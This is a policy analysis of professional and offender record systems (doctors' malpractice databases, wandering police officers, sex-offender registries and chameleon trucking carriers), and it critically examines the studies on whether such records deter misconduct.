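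Hospitals can also settle claims without creating an entry. The statute requires the payer to name the practitioner "for whose benefit the payment is made". In a practice known as the "corporate shield", the hospital pays in its own name and the patient drops the claim against the doctor, so there may be no doctor to name. QBE also points out that a claim the patient never put in writing isn't reportable, so a hospital that apologises and pays quickly can keep the doctor out of the database. That may be the best outcome for the injured patient, but it leaves the doctor's next employer uninformed.

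Waters and colleagues measured what happened to claims, not how often doctors injured patients. Their findings show that doctors care about having an entry, which is necessary for deterrence, but not that doctors became more careful.

### Reports that lead to no action

When a hospital does report a doctor, it must send a copy to the state licensing board, which can stop the doctor from practising anywhere in the state. Boards find these reports unusually useful because other doctors have already investigated the case. In Arizona in 1995, 17% of hospital reports ended in discipline, compared with 2% of complaints from all sources.

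Even so, state boards had taken no action against 55% of the 10,672 doctors in the NPDB whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their privileges (Public Citizen, 2011). A board can have good reasons not to act. The hospital may have restricted only one type of operation, or its evidence may have been too weak to justify taking away a doctor's livelihood.

Those reasons are less convincing when several reports concern the same doctor. Levine and Wolfe counted 952 doctors with at least two hospital reports and no later action by a licensing board, including one doctor with nine reports.

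Hospitals also receive information from boards, and sometimes seem to disregard it. Levine and Wolfe found 1,028 doctors whose first hospital report came only after a board had disciplined them. They speculate that hospitals had hired or kept some of these doctors despite the board's action, and that the doctors then got into trouble again. In 2001, a surgeon in Hawaii couldn't find the titanium rod he needed for a patient's spine and used a screwdriver instead. The patient became paraplegic and later died. Texas had already revoked the surgeon's licence and Oklahoma had suspended it, yet no colleague appears to have been monitoring his operations.

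### Fired police officers who find new jobs

Police departments have no equivalent of the NPDB that covers every serious disciplinary action. Until recently, it wasn't clear how many officers lost one police job and found another. Grunwald and Rappaport, in *The Wandering Officer* (2020), answered that question for Florida, which keeps unusually good employment records. They followed all 98,000 full-time officers who worked for nearly 500 agencies over about 30 years. They define a "wandering officer" as one who was fired by a Florida police or corrections agency and later hired as a police officer by another Florida agency.

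In an average year, about 1,100 wandering officers were working, just under 3% of the state's police. The true number is probably higher, because the data leave out officers fired by agencies in other states and those who negotiated an apparently voluntary departure.

| | Never fired | Fired from last job | Fired from an earlier job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found another police job in Florida | 39% | 17% | 43% |
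| Average time to find it | 384 days | 703 days | 403 days |
| Later fired from the new job | 8.7% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| Serious complaints to the state per officer in the new job | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A recent firing hurts a police officer's job prospects more than misconduct hurts those of a financial adviser who has left a firm. Fired officers who found work tended to go to smaller agencies with less money, in places with slightly larger shares of non-white residents. Once an officer had held another job and left it voluntarily, employers no longer gave the earlier firing any weight. They should have given it some weight, because these officers were still much more likely than never-fired officers to lose their next job.

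Grunwald and Rappaport checked whether wandering officers are fired more often because they end up in places where every officer is more likely to be fired. They compared these officers with never-fired officers who had started at other agencies within 50 miles and 90 days. Of the officers fired from their last job, 18.6% also lost the new one, compared with 10.8% of the matched group. The gap remained in a comparison that also matched agencies by spending per officer.

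Another possible explanation is that chiefs watch wandering officers more closely and dismiss them more readily. Grunwald and Rappaport can't rule this out, but they think the most likely explanation is that these officers behave worse. The higher rate of complaints only partly supports their view, because many complaints begin with an investigation by the officer's own department.

Better screening would make a limited difference. By a rough calculation from Grunwald and Rappaport's figures, wandering officers (those fired by one agency and later hired by another) accounted for about 7% of later firings among all officers hired, including new recruits. Turning them away would have reduced firings by less than that, because agencies would have had to fire some of their replacements, just as they eventually fired 10.5% of new recruits.

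### Why police departments hire them

Some police departments don't know the history of the officers they hire. Tim Loehmann's first department allowed him to resign after a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. Cleveland then hired him without looking at his personnel file from that department. In 2014, as a Cleveland officer, he shot and killed Tamir Rice, who was twelve.

Other departments know about an officer's record and hire him anyway. A drug task force in Texas hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had described him as a discipline problem. In 1999 his word alone led to the arrest of about a fifth of the black adults in the small town of Tulia, and courts convicted most of them. His evidence was later discredited, and the governor pardoned the defendants in 2003.

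In Florida, ignorance is probably the less common reason. The state requires agencies to find out why an applicant left each earlier police job, and it keeps a central employment record that they can consult. Grunwald and Rappaport consider four other explanations:

- Chiefs may underestimate the risk. Some think that an officer who has been given a second chance will try harder, and few departments hire enough fired officers to notice that the opposite is more common.
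- There may be no better applicants, especially where pay is low. The comparison with similarly funded agencies nearby suggests that this is at most part of the answer, though Grunwald and Rappaport couldn't see who had actually applied for each job.
- Wandering officers have advantages. Most Florida agencies pay for a new recruit's training, whereas an experienced officer can start quickly. Some chiefs may also want an aggressive officer for a tough area, or feel loyalty to a colleague whom they think another department treated unfairly.
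- Somebody else often pays for the harm. Legal immunities block many lawsuits, and in some places any compensation comes out of the city's general budget rather than the police department's.

Grunwald and Rappaport suspect that several of these reasons apply. A more complete record would help only the departments that lack information. Publishing the study's results might change the minds of chiefs who underestimate the risk, but it would not fix a shortage of applicants or a department's indifference to costs that fall on others. Those problems need other remedies, such as higher pay, stronger liability or a ban on hiring fired officers, which Connecticut had already adopted.

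The last explanation applies most directly to AI agents. A firm choosing an agent to handle its customers' money might read about the agent's past failures and buy it anyway if the customers would bear most of the losses.

### Databases for checking officers from other states

Most states can decertify a police officer, which means taking away the officer's licence to work in that state. The National Decertification Index collects these decisions so that a department can check whether an applicant has lost a licence in another state.

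The index is incomplete because states don't have to contribute to it, and some have decided that it takes too much work. A bigger problem is that states rarely decertify officers. When Grunwald and Rappaport wrote, five states and the District of Columbia had no procedure for it, another 20 states required a criminal conviction first, and Louisiana hadn't decertified an officer in at least ten years. As far as they know, Florida had not decertified any of the wandering officers in their study before the job in question began. So a search of the index would have found no Florida entry for any of them, even if every state had contributed every decision.

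Grunwald and Rappaport would therefore like a national database, modeled on the NPDB, to cover at least all firings for misconduct, and probably all departures. Recording all departures would be safer, because if only firings counted, departments could let more officers resign to avoid reporting them, much as hospitals shorten suspensions.

The federal government built a broader database for its own officers. Donald Trump proposed one in 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd (Jackman and Dwoskin, 2025, *Justice Department deletes database tracking federal police misconduct*). Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2022, and the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database opened in December 2023. Federal agencies and local police could use it to check the disciplinary history of federal officers who applied for jobs. It covered nearly 150,000 officers, according to the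 Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14148 rescinds executive order that established a database*.

The database lasted little more than a year. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order along with dozens of others, and the Justice Department then shut the database down. According to CBS News' *Justice Department shuts down federal law enforcement misconduct tracker*, agencies could no longer search it or add to it. There was hardly time to learn whether it had changed any hiring decisions. The closure also shows how easily a record can disappear when the officers' employer controls it, since no officer had to apply for expungement.

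States can still share background information with one another, as Michigan Public's *Trump took down police misconduct database* (2025) explains, and some have gone further than the federal government did. In California, universities, journalists and lawyers' groups spent seven years collecting files from nearly 700 agencies. American Police Beat (2025), a magazine for police officers, reports that the resulting public database covers 12,000 cases of misconduct or use of force and that departments can search it when hiring. But in 2026, how much a department can learn about an applicant still depends heavily on where the applicant used to work. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, count 12 states where police misconduct records are fully public, 15 where access is limited and 23 where the records are confidential.

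### What happened after Chicago and New York opened their files

When a city publishes existing disciplinary files, researchers can study whether publicity itself changes behaviour. The two best-known American cases are less informative on this question than they look.

In March 2014 an Illinois appeals court ruled that the public could see complaints against Chicago police officers. That August, the police union's president warned members about it on the front page of the union newsletter. Ba and colleagues compared the six months before the ruling with the periods after the ruling and after the warning, and report that complaints fell by 37% to 60%.

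The fall is probably much smaller than that, if there was one at all. Ba and colleagues grouped officers by how many complaints they received in 2013, and four of the six months in the "before" period were also in 2013. Officers with three or more complaints that year were therefore bound to have high counts in the "before" period, and many would have had fewer complaints afterwards even without the ruling. Officers with no complaints in 2013 could only get worse, and their complaints did rise. If the groups are weighted by shifts worked, the rises and falls almost cancel out, leaving a drop of about 2% after the ruling.

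The arrest results don't have this particular flaw. Among officers with no complaints in 2013, the share of "not guilty" verdicts fell by 2.3 percentage points from 20% after the ruling, which suggests that they were making fewer weak arrests. The estimated fall was about the same for officers with the most complaints, but much less certain because there were far fewer of them. After the newsletter, the estimated fall shrank to almost nothing for that group, while officers with no complaints kept most of their improvement. Ba and colleagues conclude that publicity has the least effect on the officers who most need to change. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group in another city, so other events in Chicago could have caused the changes.

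In June 2020, New York State repealed section 50-a, the law that kept police disciplinary records secret. Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, compared incidents in New York City in the 93 days before the repeal and the 93 days after, counting only those that led to a complaint upheld by the civilian review board. Controlling for arrests, large protests and other police reforms, she estimated 1.7 fewer incidents a day after the repeal, but the 95% interval runs from about 4.2 fewer to 0.9 more.

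Nahra concludes that the repeal failed to reduce misconduct, but the figures show only that she couldn't detect a reduction, since the range includes a large fall as well as a small rise. The timing also made the repeal's effect hard to measure. The repeal came during the pandemic and just after the largest protests over Floyd's death, and police unions were still fighting the release of records in court when the study period ended. Extending the period to 2018–2022 gave a smaller estimated fall of 0.9 incidents a day, which was still not statistically significant. Philadelphia, which didn't change its law, had a larger fall than New York around the same date, though that wasn't statistically significant either.

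The repeal does seem to have helped journalists. Among articles that mentioned the review board in three news outlets, the share about police misconduct averaged 14% in the five years before 2020 and 21% from 2020 to 2024. The protests must explain some of the jump in 2020, but the share stayed higher afterwards. In the first months after the repeal, ProPublica used the newly available records to identify 86 senior members of the New York police with at least one credible allegation against them.

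New York's police department has also continued to resist. It publishes its own database of officers' disciplinary cases, but ProPublica found in 2024 that at least 88% of the cases that had appeared there since May 2021 had gone missing at some point. The department later restored some of them. A police chief in another town who checked an applicant while a case was missing could have found no record of it.

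## Sex-offender registries: police-only and public records compared

Chicago and New York each opened their police files across the whole city at once, which left researchers without a good comparison group. American sex-offender registries offer a better one. States required people convicted of sex crimes to register with the police, and many published the information only later, on different dates. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of giving the police a record from the effect of letting the neighbours read it too.

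### How the registries became public

In 1994 Congress told every state to set up a sex-offender registry for the police. In 1996 it passed Megan's Law, which required states to inform the public as well. Some states had already started doing so.

Registration means a convicted person gives the police an address and other details after release. Publication, which lawyers call "notification", can mean a paper list that anyone may inspect, a searchable website, letters from officials to neighbours, or a newspaper notice placed by officials. Texas began registration in 1991, opened its list to the public and started active warnings in 1995, and launched a website in 1999. Iowa began registration and limited public access on the same day in 1995.

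States also differed in whom they listed at the start. Massachusetts applied its law to convictions going back to 1981, so its registry began with nearly 8,000 people. Michigan's began empty because its law applied only to new convictions and releases.

### Separating first-time offenders from repeat offenders

In *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, Prescott and Rockoff (2011) used these differences to study 328,260 sex offences reported to the police in 15 states between 1991 and 2005. They used a difference-in-differences design with monthly offence rates. The timing of the laws probably had little to do with crime trends, because states usually acted after one notorious local crime or to meet a federal deadline, and sex crime was falling at the time.

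The police data don't show whether an offender was already on a registry. Prescott and Rockoff got round this by using the size of each registry. If a state publishes an empty list, nobody on it can change their behaviour, so any fall in crime must come from people who fear being added. An effect that grows as the list gets longer probably comes from the people on it. The estimated changes in yearly offences per 10,000 residents were:

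- registration with the police: 0.362 − 0.098 × R
- adding publication: −1.171 + 0.082 × R

R is the number of registered people per 10,000 residents, which averaged about 16. The average offence rate was 9.17.

Police registration seems to have reduced reoffending. With an average registry, the first formula gives 0.362 − 0.098 × 16 = −1.21, a 13% fall, though the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall was clearest for offences against neighbours and acquaintances, smaller and less certain for those against family and friends, and absent for those against strangers. That pattern makes sense if the police watch registered people near their homes and know whom to question after a local crime.

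Publication appears to have deterred people who were not on the registry. With an empty registry, the second formula gives 1.171 fewer offences, or about 13%. This estimate is partly an extrapolation, because few states published their registries while they were nearly empty. It also fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when Prescott and Rockoff allowed each state its own underlying trend. It remained significant when they left out Texas and Ohio, whose laws predated the data.

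Publication may have increased offending by people already listed. Each extra person on a public registry added 0.082 offences, so the benefit of publication disappeared at about 14 people per 10,000 residents (1.171 / 0.082). This effect remained after adjusting for state trends. The often-repeated claim that publication increased sex crime overall has much weaker support. *Studies question effectiveness of sex offender laws* (2011), a University of Chicago press release, says that adding publication led to slightly more reported sex crime in an average state, but the estimated increase of 0.14 offences per 10,000 residents is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

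The slope could have other causes. A long public list may carry less stigma and so deter fewer first-time offenders, though Prescott and Rockoff doubt that potential offenders know how long the list is. Parents who learn about a registered neighbour may also report more suspicions. In that case, reports of child molestation should have risen much more than reports of rape. The increases were similar in absolute terms, but reports of molestation rose more in proportion, so better reporting could explain part of the result. Victims report fewer than half of all rapes and sexual assaults to the police, so even a small change in reporting would matter.

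### Why a public record might increase reoffending

Prescott and Rockoff's explanation is that a person with little left to lose gains less from obeying the law. In an invented example, a man values a year of ordinary life at 100 and a year in prison at 20, so a year in prison would leave him 80 worse off. If he then loses his job and home because his record is published, he may value a year of ordinary life at only 50, and prison would leave him 30 worse off. He would then have less reason to fear the same sentence for a new crime.

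This also explains how one law could deter some people from offending and make others more likely to reoffend. People with clean records can stay off the public list by not offending, but those already on it, perhaps for life, get no such reward for good behaviour. The same could be true of anyone whose reputation cannot be repaired, conceivably including the maker of a notorious AI product.

Publication could still reduce reoffending if it made new crimes harder to commit. Prescott (2012) argues in *Do Sex Offender Registries Make Us Less Safe?* that this requires some potential victims to learn something new from the list and be able to protect themselves, and the offender to have difficulty targeting someone who hasn't read it. These conditions often fail. Family and friends may already know about the conviction, while strangers are unlikely to recognise the offender in time. Neighbours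 have the most to gain from the list, but they make up less than 5% of victims.

Each extra person on a public list was associated with a 0.6% to 0.8% increase in offences against every type of victim, though only the estimate for neighbours and acquaintances was clearly significant by itself. If neighbours had been protecting themselves, offences against them should instead have fallen relative to offences against strangers. One would expect such a general increase if publication made crime in general more attractive to the people listed.

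There is less direct evidence about registered people's lives. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* (Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues, 2010) cites surveys from eight states in which registered people described lost jobs, lost housing, threats and assaults. Such surveys can't show how many of these difficulties resulted from publication, since people leaving prison often struggle to find work anyway. *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (Library of Congress, 2022), a review of 28 publications for the Justice Department, found that many studies had no comparison group and that researchers often told participants what the study was about, which may have attracted people with a grievance. Publication plausibly makes an honest life harder, but nobody has shown that this led listed people to reoffend.

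### Agan's null results

In *Sex Offender Registries*, Agan (2011) tested registries in three ways and found no evidence that they work.

Agan first compared sex-crime rates in each state before and after it introduced a registry, and found no appreciable change. This conflicts less than it seems to with Prescott and Rockoff, who estimated that registration and publication together reduced offences by 1.06 per 10,000 residents in an average state, which wasn't statistically significant either. If publication deters some people but makes others more likely to offend, a study of total crime may find no change.

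Mistakes about dates could also hide an effect. Prescott and Rockoff compared their dates for the start of registration with those in three other studies, including an early version of Agan's. All four studies had the same exact date for only 12 of 51 jurisdictions.

Agan's second test followed more than 9,000 sex offenders released from prison in 1994, about half of them into states where they had to register. Those who had to register were slightly more likely to be arrested again. The difference came from crimes other than sex crimes, according to figures in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021). The odds of arrest for a new sex crime were almost identical in the two groups.

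This is harder to reconcile with Prescott and Rockoff's finding that police registration reduces reoffending, but their estimate is also suspiciously large. It implies that registering 100 people prevents about 10 reported sex offences a year. In a national sample of released sex offenders that Letourneau and colleagues cite, police rearrested only 5.3% for a sex crime within three years, or fewer than 2 in 100 a year. Police make an arrest in about a quarter of reported cases, so 100 released offenders might account for roughly 7 reported offences a year, fewer than the 10 that registration is supposed to prevent. The margin of error is wide enough to include a much smaller effect, so Prescott and Rockoff may be right that registration reduces reoffending but overestimate by how much.

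In the third test, Agan compared blocks in Washington, D.C., and found that those with more registered offenders did not have more arrests for sex crimes. Parents can therefore learn little from a list of offenders' addresses about where the next sex crime is likely to happen.

### South Carolina before and after its registry went online

South Carolina keeps everyone convicted of any of a wide range of sex crimes on its registry for life, regardless of their risk of reoffending. Letourneau and colleagues studied first-time arrests of adult men there from 1990 to 2005. First arrests for sex crimes were about 11% lower after registration began in 1995, but did not decline significantly after the registry went online in 1999.

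The 1995 law was purely a police measure for only a short time. According to Prescott and Rockoff, members of the public could ask about a named person from June 1996, and officials could warn neighbours. This makes it hard to conclude that a police registry deters first-time offenders and a website adds nothing.

The 11% fall is also weaker evidence than it seems. Between the same two periods, average monthly arrests fell by 20% for assault and 18% for robbery. In Letourneau and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for existing trends, only sex crimes showed a significant change in 1995. But their records start in 1990, so some of the men counted as first arrests in the early years must have been arrested before then, which would make first arrests of every kind appear to fall over time.

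Letourneau and colleagues also followed 6,064 men convicted of sex crimes for an average of 8.4 years. Prosecutors charged 8% of them with another sex crime. Registered men at first seemed less likely to reoffend, but only because the study had followed them for less time. Once Letourneau and colleagues allowed for that, they found that registration made no difference. They could still have missed a benefit, because the state often registered men with older convictions only after those men came into contact with the police again. They found no sign that the public registry made listed men more dangerous.

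The registry did change plea bargaining. The estimated chance that a defendant would have a sex charge reduced to a non-sex charge rose from 9% before 1995 to 15% in the next few years, and to 19% after the registry went online. Like the hospitals that suspended doctors for 30 days to avoid a report, lawyers and judges may have been trying to avoid an entry they considered too harsh. Some guilty people presumably stayed off the registry as a result. A study in New York, which bases registration requirements on each person's assessed risk, found no such change.

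Other researchers applied the same statistical method to New York and also found no deterrent effect. In remarks published by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, one of the South Carolina researchers suggests that the two states differ because of the number of people listed. South Carolina registers twice as many people as New York, so more of the public may have heard what happens to sex offenders. If that is right, a longer list might deter first-time offenders better, even if it does more damage to the people on it.

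Most people who commit sex crimes would not be on either state's registry beforehand. In New York, people with no earlier sex conviction accounted for more than 95% of sex-crime arrests over 21 years. The registry is therefore a much weaker screening tool than BrokerCheck, where about a third of new misconduct comes from advisers who already have a record.

### Twenty-five years of studies

Zgoba and Mitchell combined 18 studies of whether registration and publication laws affect reoffending. The pooled odds ratio was 0.962, meaning the odds of reoffending were 3.8% lower under the laws. The 95% interval ran from 0.685 to 1.351, or from 31% lower to 35% higher. For sex crimes alone, the odds ratio was 0.978, with a wider interval.

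The average effect that Zgoba and Mitchell report is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which doesn't establish their conclusion that the laws have no effect. The individual results range from an 82% fall in the odds to a 25-fold rise, so their average means little. They did not exclude weak studies, and they treated registration and publication as one policy, so their result can't show whether publication is worse than a police-only record.

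Their sample is also smaller than the 474,640 formerly incarcerated people they claim. That figure includes the 328,260 reported incidents in Prescott and Rockoff's data, and without them the total is about 146,000.

In *The Effect of Sex Offender Registries on Recidivism*, Carr (2015) studied a rule change in North Carolina that made small differences in the date of first registration decide whether people left the registry after ten years or stayed on it. Carr found little evidence that staying on the registry reduced new sex crimes. Research cited by Zgoba and Mitchell suggests that the risk halves with every five years a person spends in the community without reoffending, so there may have been few crimes left to prevent. This decline in risk is a good argument for letting entries lapse.

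Freeman (2025), in *The dangers of federalizing crime law*, studied the Adam Walsh Act of 2006, which pushed states to register more people for longer, based on their conviction rather than their assessed risk. Registries grew in the states that complied, but sex crimes did not fall.

Prescott and Rockoff suggest that states register most offenders with the police and publish the details of only a few. Minnesota does something similar by reserving its broadest warnings for the people it considers most dangerous. In a study described by Letourneau and colleagues, courts reconvicted 2.3% of that group for a sex crime, compared with 32.8% of similar offenders released before the law. The 32.8% figure is unusually high, which suggests the two groups weren't really alike. Minnesota also supervised the first group intensively, which may have prevented more new crimes than telling the neighbours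 did.

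## Trucking companies: safety records and changes of name

The United States keeps detailed safety records on trucking companies and their drivers. A company can escape a bad record more easily than a person on a sex-offender registry can, because it can register again with a new name, a new insurance policy and some paperwork. Government auditors have tried to count the companies that do this.

### Records on companies and drivers

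The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates companies that run trucks and buses between states, which it calls carriers. Each carrier must register for a US Department of Transportation (USDOT) number, and FMCSA files the results of its inspections, audits and crash investigations under that number. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), the industry had more than 500,000 active carriers in 2010, and 80% of them ran six vehicles or fewer.

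Drivers also have safety records, which carriers have been able to check since May 2010 through the Pre-Employment Screening Program (PSP). A PSP report shows a job applicant's crashes over the past five years and inspections over the past three. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the law behind the programme gives access to prospective employers but not to the public. Drivers can see their own files. Using PSP is voluntary, and carriers pay for each report. By August 2012, users were requesting about 70,000 reports a month. Six carriers told FMCSA that they mostly wanted to check whether applicants had left a crash or a former employer off their application.

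### Crashes at companies that screen drivers

FMCSA's *Safety Analysis and Industry Impacts of the Pre-Employment Screening Program (PSP)* (2013) compared 5,476 carriers that had used PSP with 424,943 that hadn't. It covered the year before and the year after each user's first search, and used an average start date for the non-users. It counted crashes and "out-of-service" orders, which inspectors use to take a driver off the road for a serious violation.

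| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, PSP users | 4.31 | 3.66 | −15.2% |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, non-users | 2.75 | 2.56 | −7.2% |
| Out-of-service orders per 100 driver inspections, PSP users | 4.08 | 3.43 | −16.0% |
| Out-of-service orders per 100 driver inspections, non-users | 5.07 | 5.13 | +1.2% |

Relative to non-users, users improved by 8.0 percentage points for crashes and 17.2 for out-of-service orders. FMCSA still advertises these figures as benefits of screening, for example in the flyer *Pre-Employment Screening Program* (2024).

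Both figures are probably too high, partly because the two groups differ greatly in company size. Most non-users had five drivers or fewer, while most users had more than 20. Comparing carriers within each of FMCSA's four size classes, and weighting each class by the users' own crashes and inspections, reduces the improvements to about 6 and 12 points. Carriers with more than 100 drivers accounted for 77% of the users' crashes, and their improvement in crashes was only 3.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

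The more serious problem is selection, because carriers chose whether to use PSP. Users had more crashes per vehicle than non-users both before and after they joined. Some may have joined just after a bad year, in which case their crash rate would probably have fallen anyway. Others may have hired a new safety manager who introduced PSP and better training together. FMCSA had also recently started scoring carriers on safety, and its study suggests that the scores led many of them to PSP. Carriers worried about their scores had reasons to make other improvements too.

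The study may also understate any real benefit, because it counts a carrier as a user after a single search. Some of these carriers may have hired most of their drivers without looking at a report. Giving free reports to a random group of carriers would be a better test.

Even if screening made the carriers that used it safer, it may only have moved risky drivers to carriers that don't check, much as disciplined financial advisers move to more tolerant firms. Out-of-service rates rose by 4% at the smallest carriers that didn't use screening, which is consistent with this but could have many other causes.

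The American Bus Association's *Understanding the FMCSA’s Pre-Employment Screening Program (PSP)* repeats a claim that users prevented 863 crashes. In the study, that number is an estimate of how many crashes carriers in the two middle size classes might have avoided if they had started using PSP a year earlier.

### How companies shed a bad record

A "chameleon carrier" is a company that registers under a new identity to hide its history from FMCSA. In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Two months earlier, FMCSA had ordered the operator to stop running, but the operator had carried on as a new company.

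GAO explains that a company could at that time reapply online with the same name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no procedure for noticing. Some owners made little effort to hide the connection to their old company. In 2009 GAO described a new bus company in California that had the old company's brochures and business cards on its counter. FMCSA had shut down the old company for failing to pay a fine of about $5,000.

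After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every new bus company that carried paying passengers, and in 2009 it added household movers. By May 2011 it had vetted 5,777 applicants and approved 3,248. Another 527, all movers, changed their applications to say they would be freight carriers, which FMCSA didn't vet. Officials suspected that some had switched to avoid the check.

### How GAO looked for chameleons

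The vetting left out 98% of new applicants, so GAO tried a cheaper method that could cover all of them. It compared all carriers that applied between 2005 and 2010 with those that had registered since 1974. It flagged an applicant if its details matched those of an older carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an out-of-service order or a bankruptcy.

GAO gave each pair of carriers a score based on the details they shared, with a threshold of 1.5 points:

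| Shared detail | Pairs that shared it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social security number | 201 | 2 |
| Employer's tax number | 231 | 2 |
| Dun & Bradstreet number (a commercial identifier for a business location) | 909 | 2 |
| Phone number | Not given | 1 |
| Company name and officer's name | 3,073,264 for company name; 251,337 for officer's name | 1, if both match |
| Address | 10,032,429 | 0.5 |

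One applicant had the same company name, officer and phone number as a carrier that FMCSA had ordered off the road after a crash. That pair scored 2 points. Another applicant matched an older carrier on six details, but GAO didn't flag it because the older carrier had no apparent motive.

GAO also considered using vehicle identification numbers and licence plates, but left them out of the score. Vehicles can produce false matches, since honest carriers often buy used trucks from other carriers.

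The method flagged 759 applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. The total number of applicants also grew, so the flagged share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. Of the 5,640 applicants flagged over the six years, 18% later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

That threefold difference doesn't mean flagged carriers were three times as dangerous per mile. GAO counted companies that had at least one severe crash, regardless of how much they drove, and it included applicants that never operated. An experienced owner restarting a business may be more likely than a newcomer to put trucks on the road, and may have more of them.

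GAO also did not establish that the flagged carriers were chameleons. A new applicant can match an older carrier for innocent reasons, such as a family firm registering again after a death or a divorce. GAO tested its method by comparing older carriers that had a motive with older carriers that did not. Those with a motive were 2.6 times as likely to match a new applicant in 2009 and 2.2 times as likely in 2010. If the match rate among carriers without a motive is the rate of innocent matches for all older carriers, then roughly 40% to 45% of the flagged matches could be innocent. The true share could be higher, because large carriers probably have both more crashes and more sister companies.

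The method must also have missed the more careful chameleons. Only 1,341 pairs shared any of the three identification numbers, so GAO must have flagged at least three-quarters of its suspects by matching only names, phone numbers and addresses. An owner who changed all of those would probably have avoided detection.

### Proving that two companies are the same

Before FMCSA grants a carrier permission to operate, it can demand information and refuse an applicant that doesn't provide it. Afterwards, FMCSA has to prove that the new company is the legal successor of the old one. In 2012 the rules for this differed between states:

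- Texas held the new company responsible only if it had expressly accepted the old one's liabilities.
- Florida required the same people to be behind both companies, so an owner could frustrate the case by naming a spouse as the new company's officer.
- New York made a case difficult if the two companies had operated at the same time.

A 2010 ruling left it unclear whether FMCSA should use state rules or a federal rule. Officials in its southern region told GAO that cases that had taken three to six weeks were taking six to twelve months. FMCSA can merge the two safety histories under one number if it wins the case or the owner confesses.

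The fine for a first evasion was only $200 to $500, which could be less than the $300 fee for applying to operate. FMCSA wanted higher fines, but officials recognised that a very high fine gives a company another reason to disappear instead of paying.

### What the regulator has done since

FMCSA adopted much of GAO's advice. It began testing the same scoring formula in 2013 and, according to GAO, extended vetting to freight carriers in February 2016.

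Chameleon carriers were still a problem ten years later. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes two bills in Congress that take different approaches. The SAFE Act would help FMCSA detect fraudulent applicants before they enter the market (Betham, 2026, *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain USDOT numbers immediately (FleetOwner, 2026, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*). Acting faster would help, because the legal cases take so long. But if officials relied on matches like GAO's, they could also shut down honest companies before hearing their side.

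FMCSA has also replaced its registration system. In 2012 it was already working on a single system that would make it harder for a carrier to get several numbers. Its new system, Motus, was in use by September 2026 but still had problems. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that FMCSA had stopped enforcing the requirement to update company details every two years for carriers whose updates were due on or after 1 June. The pause may be fair to carriers that can't get the system to work, but out-of-date phone numbers and addresses make matching less reliable.

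FMCSA also warned about fake websites that imitated Motus, and in November it added registration-related fraud to the categories in its complaint centre, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA enhances complaint center to improve safety reporting* (2026). A fraudster who steals an honest carrier's identity also gets that carrier's clean record.

### Why Congress hid the comparative scores

Until December 2015, anyone could see how a freight carrier's safety compared with other carriers'. As Senator Patrick Leahy explained in the Congressional Record (2015), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) used inspections, crashes and reviews to score carriers in seven categories. It then turned the results into percentile rankings. Congress banned the public display of these rankings for freight carriers in a highway law, the FAST Act. FMCSA took them down within hours of the president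 signing the law, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA removes CSA scores in wake of highway bill signing*.

According to DAT, a company that sells data on carriers, trucking groups had argued for years that the scores didn't reflect a carrier's real crash risk. One objection was that most carriers are too small to score reliably. In FMCSA's PSP study, the smallest non-users had about three crashes a year per 100 vehicles. At that rate, a carrier with five trucks would have one crash every six or seven years. You can learn almost nothing about such a carrier from a year without a crash, but a single crash makes it look terrible. Scores based on only three or four inspections have the same problem.

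Critics also objected that the data included crashes that weren't the truck driver's fault, such as a drunk driver hitting a parked truck. Such cases may even out between carriers over many crashes, but small carriers have too few crashes to rely on that.

These flaws mattered more because customers had a legal reason to take the scores seriously. DAT mentions the fear of "negligent selection" lawsuits, in which crash victims sue the business that chose the carrier. That fear might lead a business to avoid a safe carrier whose score was poor by chance.

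The law still requires FMCSA to publish the "absolute measures", which are calculated from a carrier's own safety data without ranking it against others. FMCSA had removed those too, but restored them in March 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *News Digest* (2016). The law requires FMCSA to review and rework the scoring before it can publish freight carriers' rankings again, as CCJ's *CSA’s Safety Measurement System returns to public view with highway bill-stipulated changes* explains. The rankings still appear to be hidden. An insurer with a data team can calculate its own rankings from the published measures, but a small business shipping furniture probably won't.

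Carriers and drivers now have a better chance of correcting mistakes in their records. FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026) reports that every state must meet deadlines when someone contests an inspection or crash entry, and must explain any refusal to change it. But a five-truck carrier still has too little data for a fair ranking, even if its record is accurate.

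### Links that survive a change of name

The most useful link between an old company and a new one is a detail that unrelated companies rarely share and that is hard to change. Unrelated companies often share an address, and both addresses and phone numbers are easy to change.

The owner is a better link between the old company and the new one. GAO's data contained only 201 matches on social security numbers, so a match is strong evidence of a connection. But an owner can register the new company in a relative's name, so a registry also needs to record who controls the company and who receives its profits.

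Vehicles are harder to disguise because replacing a fleet is expensive. Inspectors have caught chameleon carriers by noticing the old company's name under fresh paint. Some states use federal grants to check the vehicle identification number and the carrier's safety status before they issue or renew a truck's registration. Companies also buy and sell used trucks legitimately, so finding the same truck at two companies is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that one is the other under a new name.

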